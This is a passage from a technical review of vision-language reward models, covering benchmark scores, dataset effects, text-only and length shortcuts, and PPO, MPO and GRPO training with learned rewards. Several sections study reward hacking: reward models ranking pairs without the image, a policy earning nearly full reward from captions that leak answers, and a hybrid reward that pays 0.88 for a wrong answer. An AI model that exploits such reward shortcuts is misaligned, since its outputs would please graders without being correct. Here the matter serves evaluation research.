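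Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's filtering, which didn't apply to the reasoning pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the filtering models, so its 80.9 per cent largely reflects that filtering. When the team sampled pairs at random instead, Gemini models scored above 95 per cent.

GPT-4o-mini took no part in the filtering, so its errors are more informative. It failed about two-thirds of the time, while a judge that couldn't see the photograph and guessed would fail half the time, so poor perception alone can't explain the result. VLM judges in general are probably biased towards some feature of the rejected answers, such as a richer or more confident description. Length is an unlikely cause, because the differences in word count between chosen and rejected answers centre on zero.

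The reasoning error rate of 41.8 per cent is also only about eight points better than guessing, and it includes failures to read the figure. The category's mathematics questions come from parts of the MathVerse benchmark that depend heavily on the figure, but Li and colleagues count every mistake in the category as a reasoning error. If an answer misreads a 30-degree angle as 90 degrees and then calculates correctly, a judge that accepts it has failed to check the figure.

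Larger models made fewer counting and reasoning errors. Qwen2-VL's counting error rate fell from 74.1 per cent at 7B parameters to 55.9 per cent at 72B, while reasoning error rates fell by an average of 6.0 points across model families. But the counting error rate started higher, and the 72B model still did worse at counting than random guessing would.

### Scores by category

Reward models trained on preference pairs show a different pattern from prompted VLMs. The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench in per cent, with GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro for comparison. The third column of scores is calculated from the published figures and covers the 932 general and hallucination pairs combined.

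| Model | General | Hallucination | Both combined | Reasoning | Overall | Mean of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 84.7 | 62.5 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| R1-Reward | 63.8 | 85.7 | 74.4 | 64.8 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
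| BaseReward | 81.8 | 92.2 | 86.8 | 68.6 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| VL-MDR (2026) | 71.3 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

In the BaseReward paper, Zhang and colleagues give BaseReward 68.6 for general questions and 81.8 for reasoning, but these two labels appear to be swapped. The reported overall accuracy comes out exactly if 68.6 belongs to a category of 318 pairs, which is the size of the reasoning category:

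$$\frac{218 + 413 + 396}{318 + 448 + 484} = \frac{1027}{1250} = 82.16\%$$

This calculation also implies 448 hallucination pairs and 484 general ones, whereas the benchmark has 749 and 183. R1-Reward's scores fit the implied sizes too. About 300 pairs that other papers count as hallucination therefore seem to count as general in this one, so the first two columns aren't comparable across all the models. The combined column is comparable because both splits cover the same 932 pairs. The implied sizes also reproduce the overall scores of the paper's one-layer and SiLU reward heads (71.2 and 76.5), so the reported gain of 5.3 points appears to be right.

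BaseReward's combined score is 18.6 points higher than Gemini-1.5-Pro's, but no trained reward model in the table beats GPT-4o on reasoning. The contrast is clearest in Skywork-VL Reward, which Wang and colleagues at Skywork AI built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After reward training, the model's hallucination score rose from 42.0 to 80.0 per cent, while its reasoning score fell from 63.0 to 61.0. With 318 pairs, the two-point drop could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Most of these trained models are now weaker on reasoning than on hallucination, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for prompted judges.

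Zhang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 83.5 per cent for their 2026 model, DT2IT-MRM. That is 1.3 points higher than BaseReward, though BaseReward's two-model ensemble is more accurate than both.

### Overall accuracy against the mean of the categories

IXC-2.5-Reward beats Gemini-1.5-Pro by 7.5 points on average accuracy across categories, but it ranked fewer pairs correctly in total, so it trails by 1.4 points on overall accuracy.

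| Category | IXC-2.5-Reward | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Difference | Effect on the mean of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (183 pairs) | 155 | 93 | +62 | +11.3 points |
| Hallucination (749) | 468 | 543 | −75 | −3.3 points |
| Reasoning (318) | 200 | 204 | −4 | −0.4 points |
| Total (1,250) | 823 | 840 | −17 | +7.5 points |

The general category is about a quarter the size of the hallucination category, so each general pair has about four times as much influence on the mean as a hallucination pair. Li and colleagues recommend the mean because the categories are so uneven, but it makes a model's rank depend heavily on the 183 general pairs. Neither measure reflects how often users ask each kind of question. A developer who mainly wants to stop a VLM from inventing objects should look at the hallucination score instead.

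Zang and colleagues attribute IXC-2.5-Reward's high general score to how rarely it produces ties. Prompted VLMs often judged both answers equally good, while a scalar model nearly always gives them different scores. That could explain IXC-2.5-Reward's lead over Gemini but not over Skywork-VL Reward, which is also a scalar model. IXC-2.5-Reward may also have scored well because it was trained on WildVision-Battle and VLFeedback, and Li and colleagues took the general pairs from WildVision and VLFeedback. Skywork's list of open training data includes neither.

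When Wang and colleagues tested IXC-2.5-Reward themselves, it scored 80.3 per cent on general questions, 65.3 on hallucination and 60.4 on reasoning. Compared with the original results, it correctly ranked about eight fewer general pairs, 21 more hallucination pairs and eight fewer reasoning pairs. Overall accuracy rose slightly to 66.3 per cent, while the mean of the three category scores fell to 68.6.

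The Skywork paper gives no reason for the difference. *Learning What Matters* reports almost the same scores as the rerun (80.1, 65.3 and 60.3), so a simple mistake is unlikely. Its percentages fit a version of the benchmark with three pairs missing (1,247 in total), but that can't account for at least 37 changed verdicts. A scalar model doesn't sample text, so the same weights and inputs should give nearly the same scores. The two teams may have used a different checkpoint, image size or prompt format from the original.

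Prompted judges' scores can vary much more between papers. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 42.0 per cent on hallucination in the Skywork paper and 21.8 in *Learning What Matters*. Small differences between scores from separate papers therefore mean little.

### What each training dataset teaches

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 11 preference datasets to find out what each dataset contributes. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the models trained on the seven datasets they kept for BaseReward. The first two score columns come from VL-RewardBench and use the paper's own split between the categories. The other three come from Multimodal RewardBench.

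| Training data | Hallucination | General | Human preference | Correctness | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 92.4 | 71.7 | 49.2 | 61.2 | 79.5 |
| MMPR | 95.5 | 80.0 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 84.0 |
| R1-Reward's data | 78.4 | 79.8 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Olmo-2 (text only) | 57.6 | 72.5 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 85.6 |
| Tulu-3 (text only) | 60.4 | 63.4 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 83.0 |
| Ultra-Hard (text only) | 62.6 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 63.4 | 85.8 |
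| Mixed collection (text only) | 61.6 | 75.5 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 83.8 |

Reward models trained on RLAIF-V or MMPR have by far the best hallucination scores, but they do no better than chance at predicting which answer people prefer. The labels explain much of this. RLAIF-V's labels are based on the number of unsupported claims, and MMPR's on whether the final answer is correct or whether the model could see the image. Neither set of labels rewards a clear explanation or a suitable tone. Reward models trained on any of the text-only datasets predict human preference better.

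The same two datasets help little with reasoning. The reward model trained on RLAIF-V scored 55.4 per cent on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, and the one trained on MMPR scored 60.7 per cent, although MMPR includes many reasoning questions with answer keys. The model trained on R1-Reward's data scored 68.6 per cent.

Training on data with images isn't enough either. Reward models trained only on OmniAlign-V or the MM-IFEngine pairs scored 46.0 and 43.2 per cent on VL-RewardBench, lower than models trained on any of the four text datasets in the table. Zhang and colleagues left both image datasets out of BaseReward's training data.

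### Better perception or a closer match

The reward model may have scored 95.5 per cent on hallucination because it has become better at checking an answer against an image, or because its training pairs resemble the test pairs and it has learned what wrong answers in this benchmark look like.

The hallucination data showed no advantage on Multimodal RewardBench's visual questions. The RLAIF-V model scored 79.5 per cent and the MMPR model 84.0, while models trained on text-only datasets scored between 83.0 and 85.8. A general improvement in perception should have helped on this test, although it leaves little room for improvement (GPT-4o scores 87.2). Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.7 as a prompted judge without preference training. Text pairs can't teach a model to see, so they probably helped it use visual abilities it already had.

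The results on MM-RLHF-RewardBench also suggest that the MMPR and RLAIF-V models are not much better at visual checking. The MMPR model ranked 64.1 per cent of the pairs correctly and the RLAIF-V model 72.4 per cent, compared with 78.8 to 84.7 per cent for the four text-only models in the table. The benchmark is small and reflects human preference as well as accuracy, so it isn't a pure test of perception. But its pairs concern images and video, so a large improvement in visual checking should have raised the two models' scores.

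The scores near 50 on human preference don't show whether the reward models miss visual errors, because a model with perfect perception could still fail to predict which of two accurate answers people would prefer.

Li and colleagues took VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs from POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V. A reward model trained on all of RLAIF-V may have seen some of the test pairs during training, and the BaseReward paper doesn't mention removing them when it describes its data. All five trained models in the table of category scores learned from at least one of the benchmark's source datasets. MM-RLHF-Reward, whose main training data came from elsewhere, scores 50.5 per cent on hallucination.

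Memorised pairs can't be the whole explanation, though. MMPR isn't one of the benchmark's sources, yet training on it gives the highest hallucination score. IXC-2.5-Reward was trained on RLAIF-V but scores only 62.5, perhaps because its much broader training mixture diluted the effect.

DT2IT-MRM provides stronger evidence against memorisation. Zhang and colleagues trained it on four of the five preference datasets behind the general and hallucination pairs, but removed overlapping data. In a separate experiment, a model trained on only 83,000 of the team's newly generated pairs scored 76.3 per cent overall. Even if it had scored 80 per cent on both general questions and reasoning, it would have needed about 74 per cent on hallucination to reach that total. A reward model can therefore learn to catch many of these errors without training on the source datasets.

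The most likely explanation is that the training and test pairs are alike. RLAIF-V's pairs and MMPR's blind continuations, like the test pairs from RLHF-V and POVID, usually compare an answer with a similar one that contains more unsupported claims. Training on such pairs teaches a reward model to focus on the claim that differs, though a model trained on POVID's pairs may learn the editing pattern instead.

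That skill is narrower than general visual understanding, but it suits many practical uses, such as best-of-N and GRPO, where the answers come from one model and may differ in only a few claims. The benchmark can't show how well the skill transfers to a new policy's mistakes. A fairer test would exclude all of the benchmark's images and questions from the training data and use errors from VLMs that supplied answers for neither the training data nor the benchmark.

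Skywork-VL Reward shows that a reward model can achieve "better perception" without extracting more detail from the image. Training raised its backbone's accuracy on hallucination from 42.0 to 80.0 per cent while the vision encoder stayed frozen, so the gain must come from how the projector, language model and reward head use the encoder's features.

### Errors the tests barely cover

Some products need a VLM to mark an object with a box, for example to show a robot where the cup is. Boxing the bowl instead would be a serious error, but a judge can notice it only by comparing the coordinates with the image. Neither VL-RewardBench nor Multimodal RewardBench has a category for such answers. Yasunaga and colleagues chose the latter's six areas to cover broader abilities such as knowledge and safety. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can catch misplaced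 boxes.

VL-RewardBench counts misread text as a recognition error, but Li and colleagues discarded images with poor quality or resolution. This made the labels more reliable but probably also removed many receipts, distant signs and scanned forms that a VLM would find hard to read. Although IXC-2.5-Reward was trained partly on charts and other text-rich images, its VL-RewardBench score doesn't show how much those images helped.

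VL-RewardBench has no questions about multiple images because, by design, each pair has one image and one turn of conversation. Developers have started to train reward models with multiple images. IXC-2.5-Reward was trained on MIA-DPO, a preference dataset with multiple images, and DT2IT-MRM was trained on comparisons between two generated images. But none of the three main benchmarks has a category for errors such as attributing an object in the first photograph to the second.

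Long video remains difficult to assess as well. VL-RewardBench contains no video, and even VideoRewardBench has nothing longer than ten minutes.

Li and colleagues also excluded a common case from VL-RewardBench by discarding pairs in which both answers were wrong. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a reward model can judge which of two errors is worse, such as describing a knife that isn't in the image or miscounting the oranges. In reinforcement learning, every answer in a group may contain a mistake, and the policy learns from how the reward model ranks them.

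## Length, style and answers judged without the image

A reward model can rank a pair correctly without using the image. In the kitchen example, the wrong answer is longer because it adds a bread knife. If wrong answers are often longer in the training pairs, a reward model can learn to prefer short answers and still rank this pair correctly. A model that has learned that rejected answers tend to mention things nobody asked about would also rank it correctly. Both results count as successes in benchmark accuracy. If someone retook the photograph with a bread knife on the table, the longer answer should rank higher, but both models would still prefer the shorter one.

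### Taking the picture away

The simplest check is to remove the image and measure accuracy again. If accuracy barely falls, the reward model didn't need the image for those pairs. Removing an image also changes the input's layout, which could itself affect the model. *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about several images, therefore replaces hidden images with plain grey ones of the same size, or with images from other questions. It tests VLMs that answer questions, not reward models, but the method would work for both.

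*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) explains that greying out images at test time shows whether a trained model uses them, while greying them out during training shows whether the model learned anything from them. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiment, a policy trained on real images scored zero on grey test images, and one trained on grey images gained essentially nothing on real ones. Yet on Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions, training without images had recovered much of the usual gain. Another policy in the paper was trained on images with captions that gave away the answers. It earned nearly full reward without learning the visual skill, so including an image in every training example does not guarantee that a model learns to use images.

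Two other checks leave the image unchanged. One keeps only pairs whose answers match in length. The other tests the reward model on pairs that another team built using a different method, where the old shortcuts may no longer work.

Pairwise judges can also use the order of the answers as a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DT2IT-MRM, report that R1-Reward's original evaluation always put the chosen answer first. In their own run, R1-Reward scored 50.8 per cent on VL-RewardBench instead of 71.9, though they also found that repetitive output often made its verdict hard to identify.

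### Longer replies, higher scores

Zang and colleagues tested their filter for overlong chosen answers by training a second reward model without it and using each reward model to train a chat model with PPO. The table shows the average reply length on WildVision, a benchmark of real users' requests, and the scores on four chat and instruction-following benchmarks.

| Reward model | Tokens per reply | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
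|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the length filter | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Without it | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

Without the filter, replies were 32 per cent longer and all four scores rose. Zang and colleagues kept the filter anyway. They explain that these benchmarks use judge models such as GPT-4, which tend to favour longer replies, and that the grading instructions don't penalise unnecessary detail.

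This was a sensible choice for a chat product, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra 87 tokens were padding. Some may have made the replies more complete, which could matter on a test of instruction following. The reward model and the benchmark judges may both favour longer replies, so settling the question could require people to compare the two sets.

Scores can also rise without much extra length. When the team sampled four replies from the filtered chat model and kept the one IXC-2.5-Reward scored highest, the average length rose only from 274 to 283 tokens, while the WildVision score rose to 77.7.

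The filter deals only with length, and IXC-2.5-Reward remains sensitive to other aspects of style. RM-Bench, a text-only test, has three levels. On the easy level, style cues help to identify the better answer, and IXC-2.5-Reward scores 87.5 per cent. On the normal level, both answers share a style, and its score drops to 71.3 per cent. On the hard level, the worse answer has the more attractive style, and the model scores 47.4 per cent, which is about chance. Text-only reward models have the same weakness. Skywork-Reward-Llama3.1-8B falls from 89.0 per cent on the easy level to 46.6 on the hard one. The BaseReward team tried dividing scores by the logarithm of length, but this didn't improve accuracy.

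### Two correct solutions, 21 points apart

Wang and colleagues present their geometry example as evidence that Skywork-VL Reward is sensitive to the quality of reasoning. Both solutions get the sector's area right, but their scores are 5.86 and −15.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring the first is

$$\sigma(5.86 - (-15.5)) = \sigma(21.36) \approx 0.9999999995,$$

or odds of about 1.9 billion to one. No dataset of 190,000 comparisons could justify that much confidence about two correct solutions. Nothing in the pairwise loss stops scores from drifting this far apart.

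The published explanation for the lower score is that the solution has too many "waits". This is presumably the team's own interpretation, since the model outputs only a number. The higher-scoring solution uses "wait" four times and the other about a dozen times. Both apply the same formula to the same angle and radius, and both recheck steps that were already right. The higher-scoring one also ends with a separate line giving the option letter, as instructed in the prompt. That could matter a good deal, because Skywork-VL Reward computes its score from the last token.

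In the team's second, similar example, two answers correctly name Nigeria as the country with the longest bar in a chart, and the one that lists all the percentages twice gets a score of −10.36. In both examples the two answers agree about the picture, so the image can't explain the difference in their scores.

Preferring the tidier solution is reasonable, since few readers want to see the same division checked five times, but the preference is mostly about presentation. To show that Skywork-VL Reward scores reasoning, the team would need two more solutions to the sector problem, one tidy and one rambling, both with the 10-degree angle misread as 30 degrees. If the tidy wrong solution scored higher than the rambling correct one, style would be outweighing correctness. A quicker test would be to delete most of the "waits" from the low-scoring solution and score it again, which would show whether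 the team's explanation is right.

### Rankings that survive without the image

The most direct study of this problem is *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu. The team trained scalar reward models, built on InternVL2-8B with a linear head, on three preference datasets: VLFeedback (GPT-4V's ratings), POVID (inserted errors) and RLHF-V (human corrections). No image appeared in both the training and test sets.

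The images were first removed during training, at test time, or both. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Images in training | Images at test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A reward model that never saw an image did almost as well as one that always saw them. The POVID result is the most striking, because every rejected answer in that dataset is wrong about a picture, yet the model identified 99.5 per cent of them from the text alone. Some of the text cues it used may be sensible, since a bread knife is less common in kitchen photographs than a cup. But a reward model that relies on such cues will penalise an answer that correctly reports an unusual object.

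The team then tested each reward model, with images, on the other two datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Reward models average 91.4 per cent accuracy on the dataset they were trained on, but 68.1 per cent on the others. Dataset size explains little of this drop. A reward model trained on only 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 training instructions averaged 78.8 per cent on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3 per cent for one trained on the full set.

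Besides shortcuts, slight differences in what the datasets reward could explain the fall. VLFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness and ethics as well as accuracy. But POVID and RLHF-V both focus on hallucination, and the reward model with a perfect score on POVID does no better than chance on RLHF-V.

Length accounts for part of that failure. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5 per cent of POVID's training pairs but 67.8 per cent of RLHF-V's, so a habit of preferring short answers would help on POVID and hurt on RLHF-V. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy, because they had learned other patterns too. In one POVID example, the rejected answer contains descriptions unrelated to the question. After the team edited both answers slightly, neither the text-only reward model nor the one with images ranked the pair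 correctly.

The team also measured whether the two kinds of reward model tend to fail on the same pairs. It split each unfamiliar test set into pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. The reward model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. This suggests that it relies heavily on text, though the figure probably overstates how much, because the second group will also contain more mislabelled and difficult pairs.

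### Weighting the pairs that text can't decide

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and use its failures as a guide. The main model's loss on each pair is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t},$$

where $L$ is the main model's loss on the pair and $L_t$ is the text-only model's. Suppose the main model scores the chosen answer 0.5 above the rejected one in two different pairs, which gives a loss of 0.47 each time. In the first pair, the text-only model also prefers the chosen answer, by 2 points. Its loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.21. In the second, the text-only model prefers the rejected answer by 1 point, so its loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.73. The second pair therefore counts about three and a half times as much. After training, the developer discards the text-only model, so scoring costs no more than before.

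The 8B model's average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, while its accuracy on the original datasets fell from 91.4 to 90.2. On the unfamiliar datasets, a 4B version gained 6.8 points and a 2B version gained 6.4. The 8B model is still almost 12 points less accurate on the unfamiliar datasets than on the original ones.

A mislabeled pair can look like one that needs the image. If both models confidently predict the opposite label, their losses are about equal and the pair's weight is about 0.5, more than twice that of the first pair in the example. The method therefore probably works best on already cleaned data.

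The team also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the results. MMHal-V measures faithfulness to the image, and the other two benchmarks are broader.

| Training data | Method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | none | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
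| POVID | standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. Without it, the RLHF-V reward model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points compared with using no reward model, even though it ranked 87 per cent of its own test pairs correctly. With 64 answers to choose from, a reward model has many chances to pick one that fits its shortcut. Some of the differences could reflect GPT-4o's bias towards longer answers, but that can't easily explain the consistent pattern on MMHal-V, where GPT-4o had access to the image when it checked the answers for hallucinations.

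### Why text-only training does so well

A result from the BaseReward experiments is harder to interpret if text cues can substitute for visual judgement. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the text-only pairs of Olmo-2, and the model scored 71.4 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench. Training on MMPR, a multimodal set more than five times as large, gave 69.8 per cent, and training on RLAIF-V gave 65.3. The finished BaseReward, which used more than seven times as many pairs as Olmo-2 contains, scored only 1.4 points higher than the model trained on Olmo-2.

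One explanation is that judgement learned from text transfers to images. Text pairs may train a VLM to detect when an answer contradicts the information it has, whether from a document or a photograph. *MSRL*'s gains from training on text preferences before images are consistent with this.

The other explanation is that much of the benchmark can be judged with little use of the image. The clearest case is its public safety section, where a reward model could get full marks by always preferring "unclear".

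MMPR does better than Olmo-2 on that section, however (97.7 per cent against 85.4), so Olmo-2's overall lead comes from other areas, including human preference (11.7 points ahead), coding (7.2), knowledge (6.2) and correctness (5.3). Text pairs could plausibly teach a model to judge clarity, code and facts, which is useful whether or not a question comes with a picture. Some transfer therefore seems likely, but it may mostly involve skills that have little to do with vision.

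Transfer is much weaker when the error is visual. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the model trained on Olmo-2 scores more than 30 points below those trained on RLAIF-V and MMPR. Their lead probably comes largely from the similarity between their training pairs and the test pairs, and part of that similarity may be in the wording alone. Two of the three sources of these test pairs are POVID and RLHF-V, which Li and colleagues' text-only models ranked well. The benchmark's filtering may have removed some of the easiest text cues, but a VLM that hadn't been trained on such pairs wouldn't have detected their patterns.

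Greying out the test images would help separate the two explanations. If the model trained on Olmo-2 still scored near 85.6 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench's visual questions, those questions could mostly be answered without the images. If its score fell to about 50 per cent, the model must have been using the images, and text training would have taught it to use them better. The same test on VL-RewardBench would show how much of a high hallucination score comes from wording. Outsiders can't run the test on BaseReward, which isn't open according to Zhang and colleagues of the DT2IT-MRM project, but they could run it on IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward, whose weights are public.

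## Training and selecting with a learned reward

A policy trained against a reward model will learn whatever the model rewards, including shortcuts. The policy's results therefore test the reward model more directly than the reward model's accuracy on preference pairs does. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran this test with PPO, Skywork AI with MPO, and ByteDance and its university partners with GRPO.

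### PPO with IXC-2.5-Reward

Zang and colleagues used IXC-2.5-Reward to train IXC-2.5-Chat from IXC-2.5 with PPO. They drew the prompts from the reward model's training data, favouring general chat and instruction following. They also included prompts on documents, mathematics and video so that the chat model wouldn't get worse at those. They initialised PPO's value model with the reward model's weights.

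PPO has to divide the credit for a score among hundreds of tokens. The team used a standard method called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\beta A_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token *t*, $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at that point, and $A_t$ is the token's advantage. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and $\beta$ to 0.95.

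The whole score usually arrives with the last token. If an answer earns 3 when the value model predicted 2, the last token gets an advantage of 1. Earlier tokens get a share of this that shrinks by a factor of about 0.94 per token, so a token ten places earlier gets 0.54 and one 100 places earlier gets 0.002. IXC-2.5-Chat's replies on WildVision average 274 tokens, so the final score has almost no direct effect on their opening sentences. If the second sentence mentions a bread knife that doesn't exist, PPO can penalise the mention only if the value model's prediction drops at that point. Starting the value model from the reward model's weights probably helps with this.

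| Benchmark | Type | IXC-2.5 | IXC-2.5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision | chat | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| MIA-Bench | instruction following | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| MM-MT | instruction following | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| MM-Vet v2 | chat | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| MMBench | knowledge | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| MMMU | knowledge | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| MMStar | knowledge | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| MathVista | reasoning | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| MathVerse | reasoning | 16.2 | 19.0 |
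| MathVision | reasoning | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| TextVQA | text in images | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| ChartQA | text in images | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| OCRBench | text in images | 69.0 | 70.0 |

A judge model scores the first four benchmarks, and the other nine are scored by comparing short answers with a key. All four judged scores rose, while the other nine changed by an average of only 0.7 points. The policy therefore became much better at chat without losing much elsewhere, as the team intended, but there is little sign that its visual perception or reasoning improved.

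The WildVision score nearly doubled, partly because IXC-2.5 started low. The best earlier open model of its size scored 67.3. The reward model was also trained on WildVision-Battle and on GPT-4o's labels. Since the chat benchmarks use judges such as GPT-4o, some of the gain may come from matching GPT-4o's preferences.

In one published example of the change in style, IXC-2.5 gives eight short suggestions for making a room look more professional, while IXC-2.5-Chat gives nine headings with 19 points beneath them. The longer answer suggests moving a printer, which the shorter one doesn't mention, so the extra length isn't necessarily padding.

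Zang and colleagues argue that PPO has an advantage over DPO because PPO learns from the policy's current answers. They didn't train IXC-2.5 with DPO on the same preference pairs, so their results show that PPO worked but not that it worked better than DPO.

### Picking answers and cleaning data

Using IXC-2.5-Reward to pick the best of four replies raised the trained chat model's WildVision score by about three points. It also raised the model's MIA-Bench score to 87.3 and its MM-MT score from 5.70 to 6.03. The MM-Vet v2 score rose by only 1.5 points.

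The team didn't try picking the best of several responses from the original IXC-2.5, a comparison that would matter to a developer with a limited budget. If picking the best of four had raised IXC-2.5's WildVision score from 37.5 to 60, for example, a developer could have gotten much of PPO's benefit without changing any weights.

The evidence for data cleaning is much weaker. Zang and colleagues scored samples from the image dataset ALLaVA and the video dataset LLaVA-Video-178K, then published some low-scoring ones with human experts' explanations of what was wrong with each. These examples show that low scores can flag faulty samples, but not how often they flag good ones or how many faulty ones they miss. The team gives no coefficient for the correlation it claims, and it didn't compare VLMs trained with and without the low-scoring samples.

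### Skywork's preference pairs for MPO

Wang and colleagues built MPO by adding a quality loss and a generation loss to DPO's loss. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Each score measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much the answer's probability has changed since training began. Both scores start at 0, which gives a DPO loss of 0.69. If training moves the chosen answer's score to −2 and the rejected answer's to −4, the gap grows to 2 and the loss falls to 0.13, even though the policy has become less likely to write the chosen answer.

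MPO's other two losses counteract this. The quality loss is calculated for each answer separately. With the boundary between good and bad set at zero for simplicity, this loss rises from 1.39 to 2.15 for the pair because the chosen answer is now below the boundary. The generation loss also rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable.

Skywork AI applied MPO to the VLM behind its R1V2 reasoning model. Wang and colleagues at Skywork compared three models as sources of the preference signal and measured accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images.

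| Preference signal | MathVista, per cent |
|---|---|
| None (before MPO) | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM | 71.2 |
| InternVL3-8B, a general VLM | 71.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.5 |

A general VLM already provides 2.6 of the 4.3 points gained, so Skywork-VL Reward adds 1.7 points, or about 17 questions on MathVista's usual 1,000-question test set. The result favours the trained reward model, but a second run could easily shrink the lead, and the team reports only one benchmark.

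Skywork's experiment doesn't show whether selecting pairs with a learned reward works better for mathematics than simply matching final answers to an answer key, which would have been a more demanding baseline. The original MPO work built many of its pairs with an answer key, and its 8B model came close to a VLM almost ten times as large on MathVista.

### Rule, learned and hybrid rewards for BaseReward

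Zhang and colleagues did compare a learned reward with an answer key. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each prompt and going through the prompts once. The prompts covered perception, charts and reasoning, and all of them had known answers. The rule gave 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise, while the learned reward was BaseReward's score. The hybrid used the rule first and BaseReward only when the match failed:

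$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the known answer} \\ \sigma(r(y)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r(y)$ is BaseReward's raw score, which the sigmoid function turns into a number between 0 and 1. The team also trained a policy with R1-Reward.

| Test | Before training | Rule | R1-Reward | BaseReward | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 46.3 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
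| MMBench | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 36.4 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| MMStar | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| V* | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-Wild (chat) | 82.3 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WildVision (chat) | 48.4 | 46.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MathVista | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.3 |

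Training with the rule-based reward raised the policy's MathVista score but made it worse at chat, perhaps because an exact match rewards short answers with no explanation. Training with BaseReward alone improved chat but lowered the MathVista score by 0.9 points. That loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that BaseReward helped with mathematics. The hybrid reward scored highest or joint highest on every test except V*, where it trailed BaseReward alone by half a point, equivalent to one of the test's 191 questions.

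Part of the chat gain could again come from longer replies, since a judge model scores the WildVision replies, and Zhang and colleagues don't report their length. Longer replies wouldn't explain the hybrid's gains on hallucination and MathVista.

The BaseReward paper claims that BaseReward beats R1-Reward "across all the benchmarks", but its table shows BaseReward ahead on only seven of nine. The policy trained with R1-Reward scores slightly higher on the other two, by 0.1 points on MMBench and 0.3 on MathVista. The hybrid reward beats R1-Reward on all nine, but its policy also learned from the known answers, and the team didn't test R1-Reward in a hybrid.

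### How a wrong answer earns 0.88

The hybrid formula can reward a wrong answer almost as much as a correct one. A wrong answer with a raw score of 2 earns $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and a correct answer earns 1.

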